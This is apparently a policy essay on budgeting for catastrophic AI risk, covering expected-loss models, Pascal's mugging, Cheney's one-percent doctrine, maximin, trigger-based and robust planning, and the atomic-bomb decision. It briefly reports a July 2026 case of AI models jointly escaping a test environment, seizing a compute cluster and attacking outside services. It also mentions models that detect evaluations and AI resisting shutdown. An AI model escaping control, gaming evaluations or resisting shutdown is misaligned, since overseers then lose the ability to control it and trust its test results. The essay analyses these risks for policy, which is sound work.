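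In the model, people choose how much of their income to consume and how much to spend on reducing a single risk of extinction, which strikes (or doesn't) after ten years. If they spend x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and *a* measures how quickly spending removes it. Jones's main case has a 1 percent risk, half of it removable, and assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is half as large, the best share is 8.3 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way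 bigger than anything we're spending now", and his modelling suggests at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

These shares appear too high under the model's own assumptions. In the main case, removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that risk, for a benefit of about 30 percent of a year's GDP. To decide whether any spending is worthwhile, Jones multiplies this 0.3 by ten, because people spend for ten years, and gets 3, which is above the threshold of 1. But ten years of spending also cost ten times as much. Without the factor of ten, the result is 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the best budget in the main case is zero.

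The Covid-style arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If removing a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to each person, removing a third of that risk is worth about $33,000, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each person roughly $134,000.

Jones may still be right that we spend too little. A risk of 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would justify some spending even after the correction. Jones also offers a quicker estimate, which assumes that raising spending by 1 percent always lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. With the same correction, it suggests spending about 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or some $55 billion. This is higher than the main model's result because the quick estimate assumes that the first dollars reduce the risk most. Shulman and Thornley put actual spending on catastrophic AI risk below $100 million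 a year, a figure that is now probably too low, but not by enough to close the gap.

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also reach a large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that a benevolent planner choosing for all of society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid even a 1 percent risk. But this assumes the payments would make AI completely safe, so the figure can't serve as a budget for research that might fail.

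### How much is the loss worth to one country?

All three calculations treat the end of humanity as a very large number of individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) doubts that governments act on this view and uses asteroids as a test case. Like an AI catastrophe, an asteroid strike could kill everyone or only the people of one city, and no country can protect only its own citizens from the worst cases.

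Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90 percent of the larger nearby asteroids, but at first provided almost no money. Serious work on deflecting one began in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft knocked a harmless asteroid off its path. Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion of spending cut the chance of a strike fatal to Americans by 12 in a million over ten years. That is a cost of about $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the value that Jones's method would suggest. In a 2023 survey, 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority, so public indifference does not explain the low spending.

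Low spending on asteroids may mean that people care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths implies, or that they can't tell whether the government is spending enough on so rare an event. Chevalier leaves both possibilities open. Either way, the low spending shows what voters have tolerated, which is weak evidence of what would be wise but better evidence that a budget on Jones's scale would be very hard to pass.

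The spillover to other countries matters more for a security argument. If American research makes AI safer for everybody, other countries can benefit without paying. A country that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will therefore spend too little. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

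None of these calculations includes the monetary value of avoiding domination by a rival. The value of a statistical life is based on people's choices about the risk of dying, such as the extra wages they accept for dangerous work. No comparable wage data show what Americans would pay to avoid Chinese hegemony. Justifying a race by expected loss therefore requires an estimate of that harm, separate from the figures for extinction, and an estimate of how much the race would reduce it.

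### Pascal's mugging

Some critics think that multiplying a small probability by a huge loss is a trick. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue, is the best-known version of this complaint. A thief who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that the thief will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him and the offer is worth 100 on average, so he hands it over. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the thief could have promised more.

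Almost everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet, but philosophers have struggled to explain why. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person with a ticket good for one more year of life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years that works with probability 0.999. That seems an excellent deal, and so does each later swap, starting with 100 years at a probability 0.1 percent lower. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for an unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working.

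Beckstead and Thomas describe three responses to the swaps and find all of them hard to accept. One can refuse a swap at some point, giving up a vastly better prize to avoid a slight extra risk, which they call timidity. One can accept every swap, which they call recklessness. Or one can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero. The difficulty is deciding how small they must be. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, lists some proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, reasoning that this was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day and that sensible people ignored it. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and Monton chose 1 in 2 quadrillion.

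Whether a risk falls below any threshold also depends on how finely one describes events. The chance that a pandemic wipes out humanity between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055 is tiny, and so is the chance for every other hour, but ignoring every hour would mean ignoring the whole century. More complicated rules avoid this problem but have others. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any such rule leads either to conclusions as fanatical as Pascal's or to circular preferences.

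A government doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a 1 percent chance is 100 trillion times the probability Pascal gave the thief and is above every threshold on Kosonen's list. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that societies routinely guard against dangers with a chance of one in a million. Most people who work on AI safety don't think the probabilities involved are minute. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that some of them, when asked about the chance of extinction within a decade, gave answers such as 10, 20 and 50 percent.

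A better version of the objection concerns the chance of making a difference. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues that a large danger doesn't justify a measure that has almost no chance of averting it, and most individual donors would change the odds very little. A reply to the same post, under its other title *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, points out that the question is usually what society, or the United States, should do. Shulman and Thornley assume that their whole programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is above Buffon's threshold. Its AI spending would break even at a chance of 1 in 65,000, which is below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's. A strict follower of Buffon might refuse to pay at those odds, but would also have to cancel the asteroid programme.

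This still differs from road safety, because a country that puts up enough crash barriers will almost certainly save somebody, while a programme with a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe will very likely prevent none. Its officials will then have little to show for the money, which makes the programme harder to defend in a budget hearing but not necessarily worse value.

The Pascal's mugging problem returns if the stakes include everyone who might ever live. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the thief bases his case on research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. If enough future people are counted, almost any probability of saving them can justify large spending. Counting only living Americans limits the stakes. At $14.2 million each, 340 million lives are worth about $4.8 quadrillion, so a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of saving them all is worth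 48 cents.

### What would the money achieve?

The weakest premise is that governments can reduce the risk at a reasonable cost. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that in at least one of every thousand the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade. This states their belief clearly but gives no evidence for it. In Jones's main case, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.005 points, which is a twentieth of Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure for their whole programme and a hundredth of the 0.5 points they actually expect. Nobody has the data to say which estimate is closer to the truth.

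In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans says he thinks the only known way to make AI safe is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If Gans is right, safety would mostly mean giving up income and inventions, and a government can't buy much of it by funding laboratories.

The best reply is that not knowing how well the spending would work is a reason to start small and find out. A government can pay for research on controlling AI systems, keep what works and drop what doesn't, before deciding whether to eventually spend $1 billion or $50 billion. Early spending should also do more than later spending. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with two measures that each halve the probability of one step on the way to a disaster. If the risk is 1 percent, either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other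 removes only another quarter of a point. This argument supports a modest budget much better than an enormous one.

### What else could the money do?

Spending that passes the test is still not justified if another use of the money would do more good. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that officials and researchers have limited time and money and should devote most of both to more urgent harms from AI. Its argument rested partly on the claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. METR's findings at Anthropic have since made that claim out of date, so there is less reason to think that work on the danger can be put off, though the point about limited resources still holds.

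Preventing catastrophes looks like good value by American standards. Using cautious inputs, Shulman and Thornley estimate that their programme would cost about $2.2 million per American life saved, before discounting. They think it compares well with many transport and environmental rules.

If foreigners count equally, the same programme would save about 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each. A leading malaria charity saves a life for every $4,000, according to a summary of a working paper by Kosonen. By an estimate in the same summary, which Kosonen considers conservative, spending $1 billion on AI safety alone would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, that is about $12,500 a life, three times the price of preventing malaria deaths. AI safety is more cost-effective only if future generations count as well and humanity lasts at least another 265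 years or so.

Finance ministers rarely have to choose between AI safety and mosquito nets, and few countries set their defence budgets by valuing every life in the world equally. Some spending also addresses both current and future AI risks. Brookings wants work on the misbehaviour of current systems to continue, partly because it may help with more dangerous ones later. But the malaria figures show how much the ranking claim depends on whose lives count.

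### When the response does harm

Fear of a catastrophe can lead governments to act in ways that make one more likely or cause deaths in other ways. Very cautious regulation could delay cures for diseases. In earlier work, Jones found that if AI reduces ordinary mortality, people should accept relatively large risks to get it. Chevalier warns that American limits on AI could also tempt poorer countries to take more risks, because those countries have more to gain from quick growth. And a government that speeds up AI to stay ahead may raise the chance of an accident, since racing rewards those who skimp on safety.

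Doing nothing also carries risks. Jones describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because its restraint would not stop the others. He suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI needs and spending the proceeds on safety research. So the best reply to the objection is to assess each measure separately, counting its harms on the same scale as its benefits.

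The planners of the $4 billion programme might see a 60 percent chance that it will lower the probability of a $10 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points, and a 40 percent chance that it will raise the probability by the same amount. The average reduction is then only 0.02 points, which makes the programme worth $2 billion. That is half its price, so the government should turn it down. A $1 billion research project that would lower the probability by 0.02 points, with no risk of raising it, would also be worth $2 billion and should go ahead.

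## Rules for acting when the probability is disputed

A government needs a probability to weigh a $4 billion programme against a $10 trillion loss, and for AGI its officials may give it a dozen different ones. Suppose a president asks advisers how likely AGI is within five years, and their answers range from 2 to 60 percent. That range is realistic. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply a chance well below 20 percent, while most of the national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 expected AGI-like systems by 2032.

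Under the expected-loss test, a measure worth $2 billion to the most sceptical adviser would be worth $60 billion to the most worried one. An average of the advisers' answers would depend on who was consulted. Officials could act without settling the disagreement by treating any chance above 1 percent as a certainty, guarding against the worst case, agreeing in advance on a signal for action, or looking for a plan that works tolerably well whichever adviser is right.

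### The one percent doctrine

Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, intelligence officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a retired Pakistani nuclear official, in Kandahar. According to a Libyan informant, a group Mahmood had helped to found had offered Libya help with nuclear weapons, but nobody knew whether al-Qaeda had received the same offer. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Cheney responded that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

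Under Cheney's rule, a small but significant chance that something has happened is enough for the government to respond. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron explains the rule's appeal in his review of *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books (2008). Intelligence officers normally reason that the government must respond if something has happened, and they put most of their effort into finding out whether it has. Cheney's rule lets the government skip the long argument about evidence.

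Waldron then applies the rule to Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, some American officials lied about being convinced that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Others sincerely thought it possible, and might have put the odds at one in three or one in five. At those odds, a government could have compared an invasion with the alternatives, but the doctrine did not require this because the odds were far above 1 percent. The invaders found no such weapons. The war killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis and tied down so many American forces that they could not have acted on another 1 percent threat. This is Waldron's interpretation and does not prove that the doctrine caused the war. Waldron also thinks that some of the war's advocates mainly wanted to make an example of a defiant regime.

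The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the doctrine ignores what the response would cost and any new dangers it would create. For instance, a strict follower of Cheney would have to close the borders to rule out a ship carrying a nuclear bomb into an American port. That closure could kill thousands of people by making the world poorer, according to City Journal's review of Sunstein's book, *Worst-Case Scenarios*.

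Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) also offers an explanation for why the doctrine persuades people. When an outcome is vivid and frightening, he argues, people respond to how bad it is and give little thought to how likely it is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. An AI that escapes its makers' control is more like the shock than the lost $20, so people may give little thought to its probability.

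In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart did the cost-benefit calculation that Cheney wanted to skip. They estimated that annual American spending on domestic security was about $75 billion higher than in 2001. To justify the increase, they calculated, it would have to stop more than four attacks a day on the scale of the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. Their argument is strong for car bombs but weaker for the nuclear attack that worried Cheney. It also relies on a long record of terrorist attacks, which has no equivalent for AGI.

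The US government also applied the doctrine selectively. Bertram (2008) points out in *The one per cent doctrine* that the government used it for military and terrorist threats but not for climate change. No government could treat every 1 percent chance of catastrophe as a certainty, so somebody has to choose which risks qualify, and the doctrine provides no criteria for choosing.

The doctrine does not settle the advisers' dispute. It tells them to treat a threat as certain if its chance is above 1 percent, and they all put the chance of AGI above that. But AGI is not itself a harm, so they have to apply the doctrine to the harms it might cause. In the invented example from earlier, there is a 20 percent chance that AGI gives its first owner a decisive advantage and a 30 percent chance that a rival would then be first. The most sceptical adviser therefore puts the chance of domination by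 a rival at 0.12 percent, and the most worried one puts it at 3.6 percent. If AGI also brings a 10 percent chance of loss of control, their estimates of that danger are 0.2 and 6 percent. For both harms, the advisers still disagree, now about whether the chance is above or below 1 percent.

If a rival is certain to dominate the world with AGI, the country should build faster, but if humans are certain to lose control of AGI, it should stop. A worried adviser who treats both dangers as certain therefore also reaches contradictory conclusions. An adviser who keeps the estimates at 3.6 and 6 percent can at least compare the two dangers.

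### Preparing for the worst case

Maximin, a rule the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, uses no probabilities. Officials find the worst outcome each option could lead to, then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table gives invented losses, in billions of dollars, for three policies in three futures.

| Policy | No AGI within five years | AGI that is easy to control | AGI that is hard to control |
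|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Prepare | 20 | 600 | 800 |
| Crash programme | 300 | 100 | 3,000 |

In the worst case, waiting loses $1.5 trillion, preparing loses $800 billion, and a crash programme to build AGI loses $3 trillion. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, therefore favours preparing. An adviser who puts the probability at 2 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent can agree on this choice, because the rule does not use probabilities.

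Maximin's answer depends heavily on which futures are on the list. Suppose the list gains a future in which a rival is about to conquer the world, where waiting or preparing loses $10 trillion and a crash programme loses $5 trillion. Maximin now favours the crash programme, even if every adviser gives this future a one-in-a-million chance. Whoever imagines the worst future can therefore decide the policy. Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, complains that "worst-case thinking", a phrase he takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, replaces analysis with imagination.

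Fear of the same worst case can also lead people to opposite policies. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that policymakers should take precautions against the worst outcomes even though nobody knows whether AGI is possible. It notes that the fear that whoever gets AGI first will gain a permanent advantage has led to calls both for an American Manhattan Project and for military action to stop anyone from building it.

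The precautionary principle holds that governments should act against a serious hazard without waiting for proof. In an article for the Cato Institute, Sunstein argues that a strong version of it gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including inaction. In the worst case, an old American limit on arsenic in drinking water might have led to more than 100 deaths a year. But a stricter limit has a worst case too, because it costs money that people might otherwise have spent on their health. Slowing AI down, speeding it up and carrying on as before also each have a worst case.

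In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein keeps a narrower precautionary rule for catastrophes. Under this rule, governments should take even unlikely catastrophes seriously and may pay extra for a margin of safety, as householders do when they buy insurance. They must also consider what the precaution costs and any risks it creates. According to City Journal, Sunstein accepts acting on the worst case alone in only a few situations, mainly when nobody can know the probability.

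The president's advisers give estimates from 2 to 60 percent, a wide range that still excludes a good deal, including near-certainty. For cases like this, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that people judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range. Assuming that AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, that probability is 60 percent for every policy in the table. The rule then means acting on the highest estimate, which would encourage advisers to exaggerate.

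Some people would treat catastrophe as a limit on policy rather than one harm to weigh against others. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that national leaders have special duties to their own citizens but also a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. They should therefore rule out strategies that carry catastrophic and irreversible risk, and favour their own country only when choosing among the rest. This addresses a weakness in maximin, which is that governments disagree about the worst case. Washington might rank American leadership in AGI as the safest outcome and Beijing might rank it among the worst, though both would rank human extinction last. But if every available strategy carries some risk of extinction, applying the rule strictly would exclude them all. Leaders would then have to decide how much risk is too much, which again requires probabilities.

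### What astronomers do at 1 percent

A fixed trigger is a commitment to take a specified action if a specified measurement crosses a threshold. People who disagree about the future can still agree on a trigger, because sceptics who expect the measurement to stay below the threshold also expect never to have to carry out the response.

Asteroid defence guidelines set the probability of impact at which each response begins. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an object more than about 10 metres across has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. If the object is larger than 50 metres and the possible impact is less than 50 years away, a partner group of space agencies also starts planning missions that might deflect it. Under the same guidelines, governments should begin civil-defence planning when an object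 larger than 20 metres has more than a 10 percent chance of hitting within 20 years.

A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It seemed to be between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to destroy a city. By late January 2025, the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 had passed 1 percent, and the network issued its warning. Astronomers got emergency time on the James Webb Space Telescope. On 18 February, NASA put the chance at 3.1 percent, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size. Within a week, the figure fell to 0.004 percent.

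The estimated chance of an asteroid impact can rise and then collapse without anyone having made a mistake. Early observations leave a long band of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. If the Earth takes up one-hundredth of that band, the chance of an impact is roughly 1 percent. Better observations shorten the band, so as long as the Earth is still inside it, the Earth takes up a larger share and the estimate rises. Usually the band then shrinks until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

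Astronomers and Cheney both chose 1 percent as their threshold but used it very differently. At 1 percent, the astronomers tell everyone and look again, which takes some telescope time and a few meetings. They save the expensive measures for when they know more. They can set the first trigger low because a false alarm wastes little time.

### What an AI trigger could measure

Over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, which AI systems do largely by themselves. In response, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that experts set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move researchers and computing power from that work into safety research, society's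 defences, or wider use of existing AI. The institute hopes concrete thresholds would allow a compromise, since some people who disagree about pacing really disagree about how much automation is possible.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the same proposal, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing AI models, to write the guidelines. These would cover the thresholds, the human oversight that automated research requires, and how a company could reallocate its resources and stay in business. They admit they aren't certain the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm.

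The hardest part of setting a trigger for action is choosing what to measure. One candidate is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every seven months in software engineering, according to the Institute for Progress. Another is the speed of progress, but measurements of it differ. A trigger based on speed would have gone off under Anthropic's own tests, which indicated that its Mythos models had moved onto a faster trend, but not under Epoch AI's independent tests, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

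A third candidate is the share of AI research that AI does. This is probably closest to what the advisers care about, but the companies hold most of the information and have commercial reasons to be careful with it. Test scores are easier to publish, though participants in the Federation of American Scientists forum thought that benchmark-based definitions of AI were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. Models may also behave differently when tested. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that can tell when its makers are evaluating it, so they no longer trust the results.

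Governments could also wait for an incident before acting. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Even the adviser who puts the probability at 2 percent would have to accept that this happened. But this rule delays action until something has gone wrong, and the first incident might be large.

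Any trigger also needs to leave enough time to respond. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months and Congress takes 21 months to pass a law, AI will be able to do tasks eight times as long by the time the law passes. An AI trigger therefore has to go off early, or the government has to prepare its response beforehand.

The most drastic trigger so far proposed is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, from a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. A state would sabotage a rival's AI project, or even attack its data centres, if the project threatened to give the rival a monopoly on superintelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr replies that there is no obvious moment to attack, because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Two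 countries could end up watching each other for a threshold that neither can identify, and a false alarm could start a war.

Mazarr's objection is very strong against a trigger for bombing but much weaker against one for sending in more inspectors. With measurements this poor, the first response to an AI trigger should be like the astronomers' and consist mostly of gathering more information.

### Plans that hold up in many futures

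Robust planning means choosing a policy that does tolerably well in every future that officials take seriously, even if it is the best policy in none of them. One way to measure this is by regret, the difference between a policy's loss in some future and the loss under the best policy for that future. In the table, if AGI arrives and is easy to control, preparing loses $600 billion and a crash programme loses $100 billion, so preparing has a regret of $500 billion. That is the largest regret for preparing in any of the futures, while the largest is $900 billion for waiting and $2.2 trillion for a crash programme.

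Officials can also check a plan against each adviser's probability without choosing among them. Assume again that AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. At the sceptic's 2 percent, the expected loss is $25 billion from waiting and about $34 billion from preparing. At the worried adviser's 60 percent, it is $750 billion from waiting and $428 billion from preparing. So the sceptic expects preparing to lose about $9 billion more than waiting, while the worried adviser expects it to save $322 billion. The sceptic might well accept the extra $9 billion as insurance against being wrong.

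Preparing comes out ahead in this example partly because of the numbers in the last column. An adviser who is sure that AGI will be easy to control should prefer the crash programme once the chance of AGI exceeds about 36 percent. A robust plan can settle the dispute over timing without reducing the dispute over control.

Several groups have recommended this way of planning for AI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from a workshop run by the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, urges governments to prepare for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six possible strategies and then look for steps the government wouldn't regret under any of them. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which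 sets out eight possible worlds, warns that confident policies rest on unstated predictions. For example, people who want to concentrate on the most advanced models assume that rivals will struggle to copy breakthroughs, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, considers four futures in which advanced AI brings large benefits but varying amounts of damage. A country's outcome depends on the benefit left after subtracting the damage from accidents, so a country that gets AGI second but handles accidents better could overtake the leader. Investment in resilience helps in all four futures, and most in the worst ones. Jackson acknowledges leaving out how the gains and losses are distributed within a country. The argument also depends on the leader's advantage building up slowly enough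 for a careful rival to catch up.

The Institute for Progress turned the idea into five tests. A measure should target only serious and irreversible harms. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be cheap or useful even if automated research turns out to be unlikely. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create regulatory powers that somebody is likely to misuse. The institute identified 23 measures that it thinks pass, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and research on ways for rival states to check how each other's AI chips are being used. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on such checks.

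Some of the 23 fit the tests less well. The institute wants stricter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead and give the United States more time to manage the risks. Chinese officials are unlikely to see little downside in that, and they may respond by speeding up. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), which imagines ways that AI could go wrong, describes a different conflict. Restricting powerful models to the government and trusted companies would keep them from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power in a few hands. No plan protects equally well against both dangers, so planners have to decide which they fear more.

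### RAND's five problems

Mitre asked senators to imagine that an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd sort the possible consequences of AGI into five hard national security problems. AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim couldn't strike back. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, in favour of the states that adopt it best. It might teach non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction. It might act as an independent agent that resists being switched off. Finally, the pursuit of AGI might make countries so nervous that they start a war before anyone has built it.

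Mitre offered the list as a checklist for the Pentagon's next defence strategy. It suits robust planning, because officials can ask how a plan would perform against each problem without agreeing on how likely any of them is. Mitre also warned that progress on one problem may make others worse. For example, it said the search for a wonder weapon could add to the instability. Officials can use the checklist to find such conflicts, but they can resolve them only by ranking the five problems.

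In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue for preparedness, not for maximin as the title might suggest. The attacks of 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's plans. Officials could see many of the underlying trends but failed to plan for the most difficult turns events might take. Chorev and Predd want Washington to prepare now for the trade-offs and shifts in power that AI could force on it within the decade, whether or not its leaders are optimistic about the technology.

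This advice looks easier to follow in hindsight. Officials can see the trends behind many crises that never happen, and they can't plan for all of them in equal depth. Chorev and Predd also want steps that reduce risk and steps that "turbocharge" American competitiveness, and the two may conflict. RAND has tried to rehearse such choices in exercises that simulate a crisis on the day after an AI breakthrough. In the exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants' advice again depended on how much time they thought was left and how much they thought the first country to get AGI would gain. Officials would therefore probably still be arguing about probabilities during a crisis.

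### Riding out AGI

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller, propose a strategy meant to work however quickly AGI arrives. They think an all-out race is dangerous because it rests on the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear, rather than try to win the race or slow it. They model this on the Cold War, when each superpower felt safer once it knew its forces could survive a surprise attack.

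Karl Mueller had earlier sorted the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into three groups. A state can hide or harden its facilities so that an attack is unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, for instance by sharing technology (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). Threatening retaliation is the least dependable against sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. Rideout relies mainly on making attacks fail.

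The most detailed criticism of Rideout is an anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026). It says the strategy would create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, and doubts that new bureaucracies would speed anything up. It also doubts that the strategy would be cheap, because spreading out and hardening data centres takes money and engineers away from improving AI. It adds that China might see the hardening as preparation for war.

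The post's strongest objection is that AGI might improve itself too quickly for anyone to wait out the transition. Unlike a nuclear missile, an AI system might get better on its own, and a country that merely survived the transition might no longer matter. METR's findings at Anthropic make this harder to dismiss than it was in April. In one reply, published in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a reliable strike against a well-prepared nuclear power's weapons, because the defender has too many ways to hide and vary them and the attacker could never test the plan. If so, a country that came second would at least be safe from invasion, though it could still lose a great deal of wealth and influence.

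In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is the danger because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Rideout does not require officials to choose between these views, which is an advantage when they disagree about timing, but it gives them no way to shorten the dangerous period or slow a reckless race.

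### Emergency preparedness

The cheapest proposals treat AI as governments already treat pandemics and terrorist attacks, whose timing nobody can predict either. Wasil and colleagues examine three emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign power steals the weights of a powerful model, or users bypass a public model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. For each, they ask how the federal government would find out and what it could then do.

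In the story about loss of control, a company's older model has already made its research two to three times faster, and a new one makes it ten times faster. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom to tell. National security officials have heard of an intelligence explosion but think other threats are more pressing. The paper appeared in 2024. Two years later, METR found a speed-up at Anthropic that is uncomfortably close to the start of the story, though the two measures are not the same.

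Wasil and colleagues make ten recommendations. Officials would regularly interview AI company employees, staff a hotline with people who understand AI emergencies, and place inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power stations. An AI emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the president's security advisers. Agencies would write plans for particular emergencies, decide what would trigger each one, and test them with drills.

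Their standard for including a threat is that it be plausible, which they explicitly distinguish from certain. The standard sets no minimum probability, and a critic could fairly say that it admits as many threats as Cheney's did. It does less harm here because the response is a telephone line and a drill rather than an invasion. The inspectors are more contentious. Companies would worry about their trade secrets, and a government with people inside every major AI laboratory could misuse that access.

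The adviser who puts the probability at 2 percent has little reason to refuse the cheaper items. Funding CAISI at $84 million a year for five years would cost $420 million. On the table's invented figures, that adviser expects a loss of $25 billion if the government simply waits, so the funding would pay for itself if it prevented about one-sixtieth of that loss.

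## The atomic bomb: a long shot that became a crash programme

In early 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi, a new Nobel laureate, thought there was about a 10 percent chance that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. By the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1.8 billion on atomic bombs and dropped two on Japan. In between, American and British officials had to decide several times how much to spend on a weapon that might not work. Their motive was fear of a German bomb, though they did not know whether one existed.

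### Ten percent

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, it can split the nucleus and release energy. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered this process, fission, in December 1938. If each split releases enough new neutrons, they split more nuclei and the reaction keeps growing. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, realised that such a chain reaction might make a bomb possible, and that physicists in Germany could reach the same conclusion. He asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to urge Enrico Fermi to keep the idea secret.

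Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying of pneumonia.

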